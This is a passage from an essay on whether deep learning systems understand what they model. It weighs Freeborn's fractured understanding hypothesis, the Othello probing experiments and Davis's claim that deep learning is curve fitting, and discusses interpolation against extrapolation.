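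Freeborn treats this as understanding the torus's overall shape, but his own fourth condition makes that doubtful. The network only outputs a number for each point. A separate program drew the surface from those numbers, and a calculation then counted the holes. Freeborn includes these steps in the system in one place, but elsewhere describes the drawing program as the human investigator's tool. If the investigator did the counting, the network contained the information about the hole but didn't derive anything from it.

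Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or the rules. It predicted legal moves with high accuracy, even when they removed large parts of the tree of possible games from the training data. A small second network could read the contents of each square from the transformer's internal numbers with an error of about 2%. Li and colleagues then altered those numbers to represent a different board. The predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it. This is stronger evidence than the torus experiment because it shows that the transformer uses its internal board to predict moves. The Othello networks that confused boards with the same legal moves suggest that such an internal board can still be incomplete.

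Freeborn's Mars experiment brings back the question of who deserves the credit. The machine that worked with orbits found an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse is from a circle) of 0.096 for Mars, close to the modern value of 0.093. But Freeborn had built in the assumptions that planets move on ellipses around the sun and that they speed up and slow down as Kepler described, so the machine only had to find the right numbers. Freeborn replies that Kepler didn't search through all possible curves either, and calls the machine's understanding genuine but conditional on those assumptions. Kepler, however, had to discover that the orbit was an ellipse, which the machine was given.

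### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn compares such systems with an ideal of scientific understanding, in which a few explicit principles explain many different facts and follow from something more fundamental. Newton's laws, which cover both cannonballs and planets, come close. Freeborn's *fractured understanding hypothesis* holds that deep learning systems often understand something real but usually fall short of this ideal. They tend to combine many rules, each reliable for some inputs, and a small change to an input can move it from one rule to another. Their internal variables rarely match the ones a scientist would choose, and some of their rules hold only in the training data.

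He gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks can represent an enormous number of patchwork solutions. Training improves a network in small steps, so it may reach a patchwork solution before a more unified one. And once the patchwork predicts well, there is little pressure to reorganize it. The addition network did eventually reorganize, but weight decay kept pushing it toward simpler solutions, and there was a simple rule to find.

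Philosophers distinguish a unified theory from a patchwork by whether evidence for one part supports the others. While the addition network was still memorizing, its correct answer to 3 + 4 gave no reason to trust its answer to 57 + 80. Once it used the same five waves to compute both, a correct answer to the first was a reason to trust its answer to the second.

The hypothesis fits the bag of heuristics in arithmetic and would explain why the same system can seem both brilliant and foolish. But it would be hard to refute, because Freeborn allows exceptions and doesn't say how fragmented a system must be to count as fractured. Two of his examples, the torus and the fully trained addition network, show little fragmentation.

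As Freeborn emphasizes, people's understanding is fragmented too. A physicist catches a ball by relying on habit rather than solving Newton's equations. Her habits work for ordinary throws and would probably fail on the moon, but we'd still say that she understands something about how balls move.

### The model's understanding and the user's

People can rely on a system without sharing whatever understanding it has. Li and colleagues' transformer contained a representation of the game board before anyone found it. Researchers first needed a fairly complicated program to read the board from the transformer's numbers. Later they noticed that the numbers represent pieces as "mine" or "theirs", not black or white, and could then read the board from the same transformer with a simple weighted sum.

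A printed tide table is only a list of times and heights, but the forecaster who made it may know a lot about the moon and the sea. If "the AI understands tides" means only that people understand tides better with its help, then a lookup table could also understand tides in that sense.

Räz's distinction between understanding a model and understanding the world with its help applies here. According to Freeborn, Sullivan argued in 2022 that whether machine learning gives people real understanding depends above all on *link uncertainty*, the gap in the evidence connecting a model to the thing it models. In the pneumonia project, knowledge of the model and knowledge of the link both helped, and neither could replace the other. The researchers could read the rule about asthma, but they couldn't have learned about the intensive care behind it by studying the model. If the rule had been hidden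 in a neural network, they wouldn't have known to ask about asthma.

### "It only fits curves"

Block's table shows that we can't conclude a system understands just because it gives the right answers. People also often make the opposite inference, that a network can't understand because it only fits curves.

The programmer Zack Davis carefully explains the facts behind it in *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation* (2024), the essay that calls deep neural networks "a curve-fitting technique". Davis worries that words like "training" make people imagine a wild animal, when engineers are adjusting a function to match examples. One of his cases is a program that learned to play Atari games. An older method, *Q-learning*, keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. Davis describes the situation in Pong with six numbers, for the positions of the paddles and the position and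 velocity of the ball. If each number takes 32 bits, the table needs up to 6 × 10^57 rows, and the program will almost never meet the same situation twice. The researchers replaced the table with a neural network, which could act sensibly in situations similar to ones it had met.

To Davis, "we replaced a table with a function approximator" is a very different story from "we evolved a digital brain". The stories do differ, but the network that replaced the table also handled cases that nobody had stored, which Block's machine can't do. Davis writes that functions are so general that he can't rule out one that implements an agent, so he isn't arguing that networks can't understand anything. He also agrees that nobody knows in detail how trained networks do their tasks.

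Readers objected that the label encourages the stronger conclusion anyway. One compared it to calling a tiger "just a set of atoms in a 3D volume", which is true but leaves out the danger. Another thought that most people picture a polynomial passing through some dots when they hear "function approximator". Davis answered that he was writing for people who had speculated a lot about AI without reading the standard textbooks. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* similarly argues that calling deep learning "simply statistics" misses crucial aspects of its success.

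The most useful objection in the discussion of Davis's essay is that the term "curve fitting" leaves out how the network computes the function. For instance, a network that approximates good chess moves might do so by looking ahead. The addition network was a fitted curve both when it had only memorized its training pairs and when it could add, so we can't use "it only fits curves" to determine at which stage it understood addition.

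The label also doesn't predict which functions a network will learn. A commenter pointed out that networks fail to find a hidden parity rule, which has a tiny solution, yet learned to predict the shape of a protein, which researchers had been unable to do for decades. Davis suggested that parity may be harder than it sounds, because in noisy data each wrong bit reverses the answer, and that protein folding may be easier, because evolution managed it. That may be right, but the explanation depends on the two problems and not on the fact that networks fit curves.

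A more careful skeptic says that networks only *interpolate*, or fill in the gaps between their examples. Freeborn describes an experiment by Gary Marcus, who used only even numbers to train a small network to return whatever number it received. It worked for other even numbers nearby and gave nonsense for odd ones. If the numbers are in binary, this is because every even number ends in 0, so the training data contain no examples of what to do with a final 1.

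This is a real weakness, but "between the examples" is hard to define when the inputs have many features. One definition uses the *convex hull*, the smallest region without dents that contains all the examples. With a single feature, it's the range from the lowest value to the highest. With 1,000 examples and 784 features that vary independently, a new input has only about a 21% chance of falling within the range already seen for every feature, and lying inside the hull is a much stricter condition. Balestriero and colleagues concluded in 2021 that nearly all practical predictions by deep networks are extrapolations in this sense. François Chollet had suggested a different definition in 2019, under which a network can interpolate within the small, structured part of the space of possible pictures that real photographs seem to occupy. Freeborn thinks both accounts are probably right. If so,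 the skeptic can't settle the matter by calling a prediction interpolation, and has to say which new inputs the network should handle and test it on them.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein argue that brains may work much as these networks do, by *direct fit*. On their view, a learner with enough parameters and enough varied experience doesn't need to discover simple rules, because it can interpolate between the cases it has met. If people recognize faces this way, anyone who says that fitting excludes understanding must also say that people don't understand faces. The hypothesis may be wrong, and the brain may do something more, but a skeptic who relies on this has to say what else the brain does and check that the network doesn't do it too.
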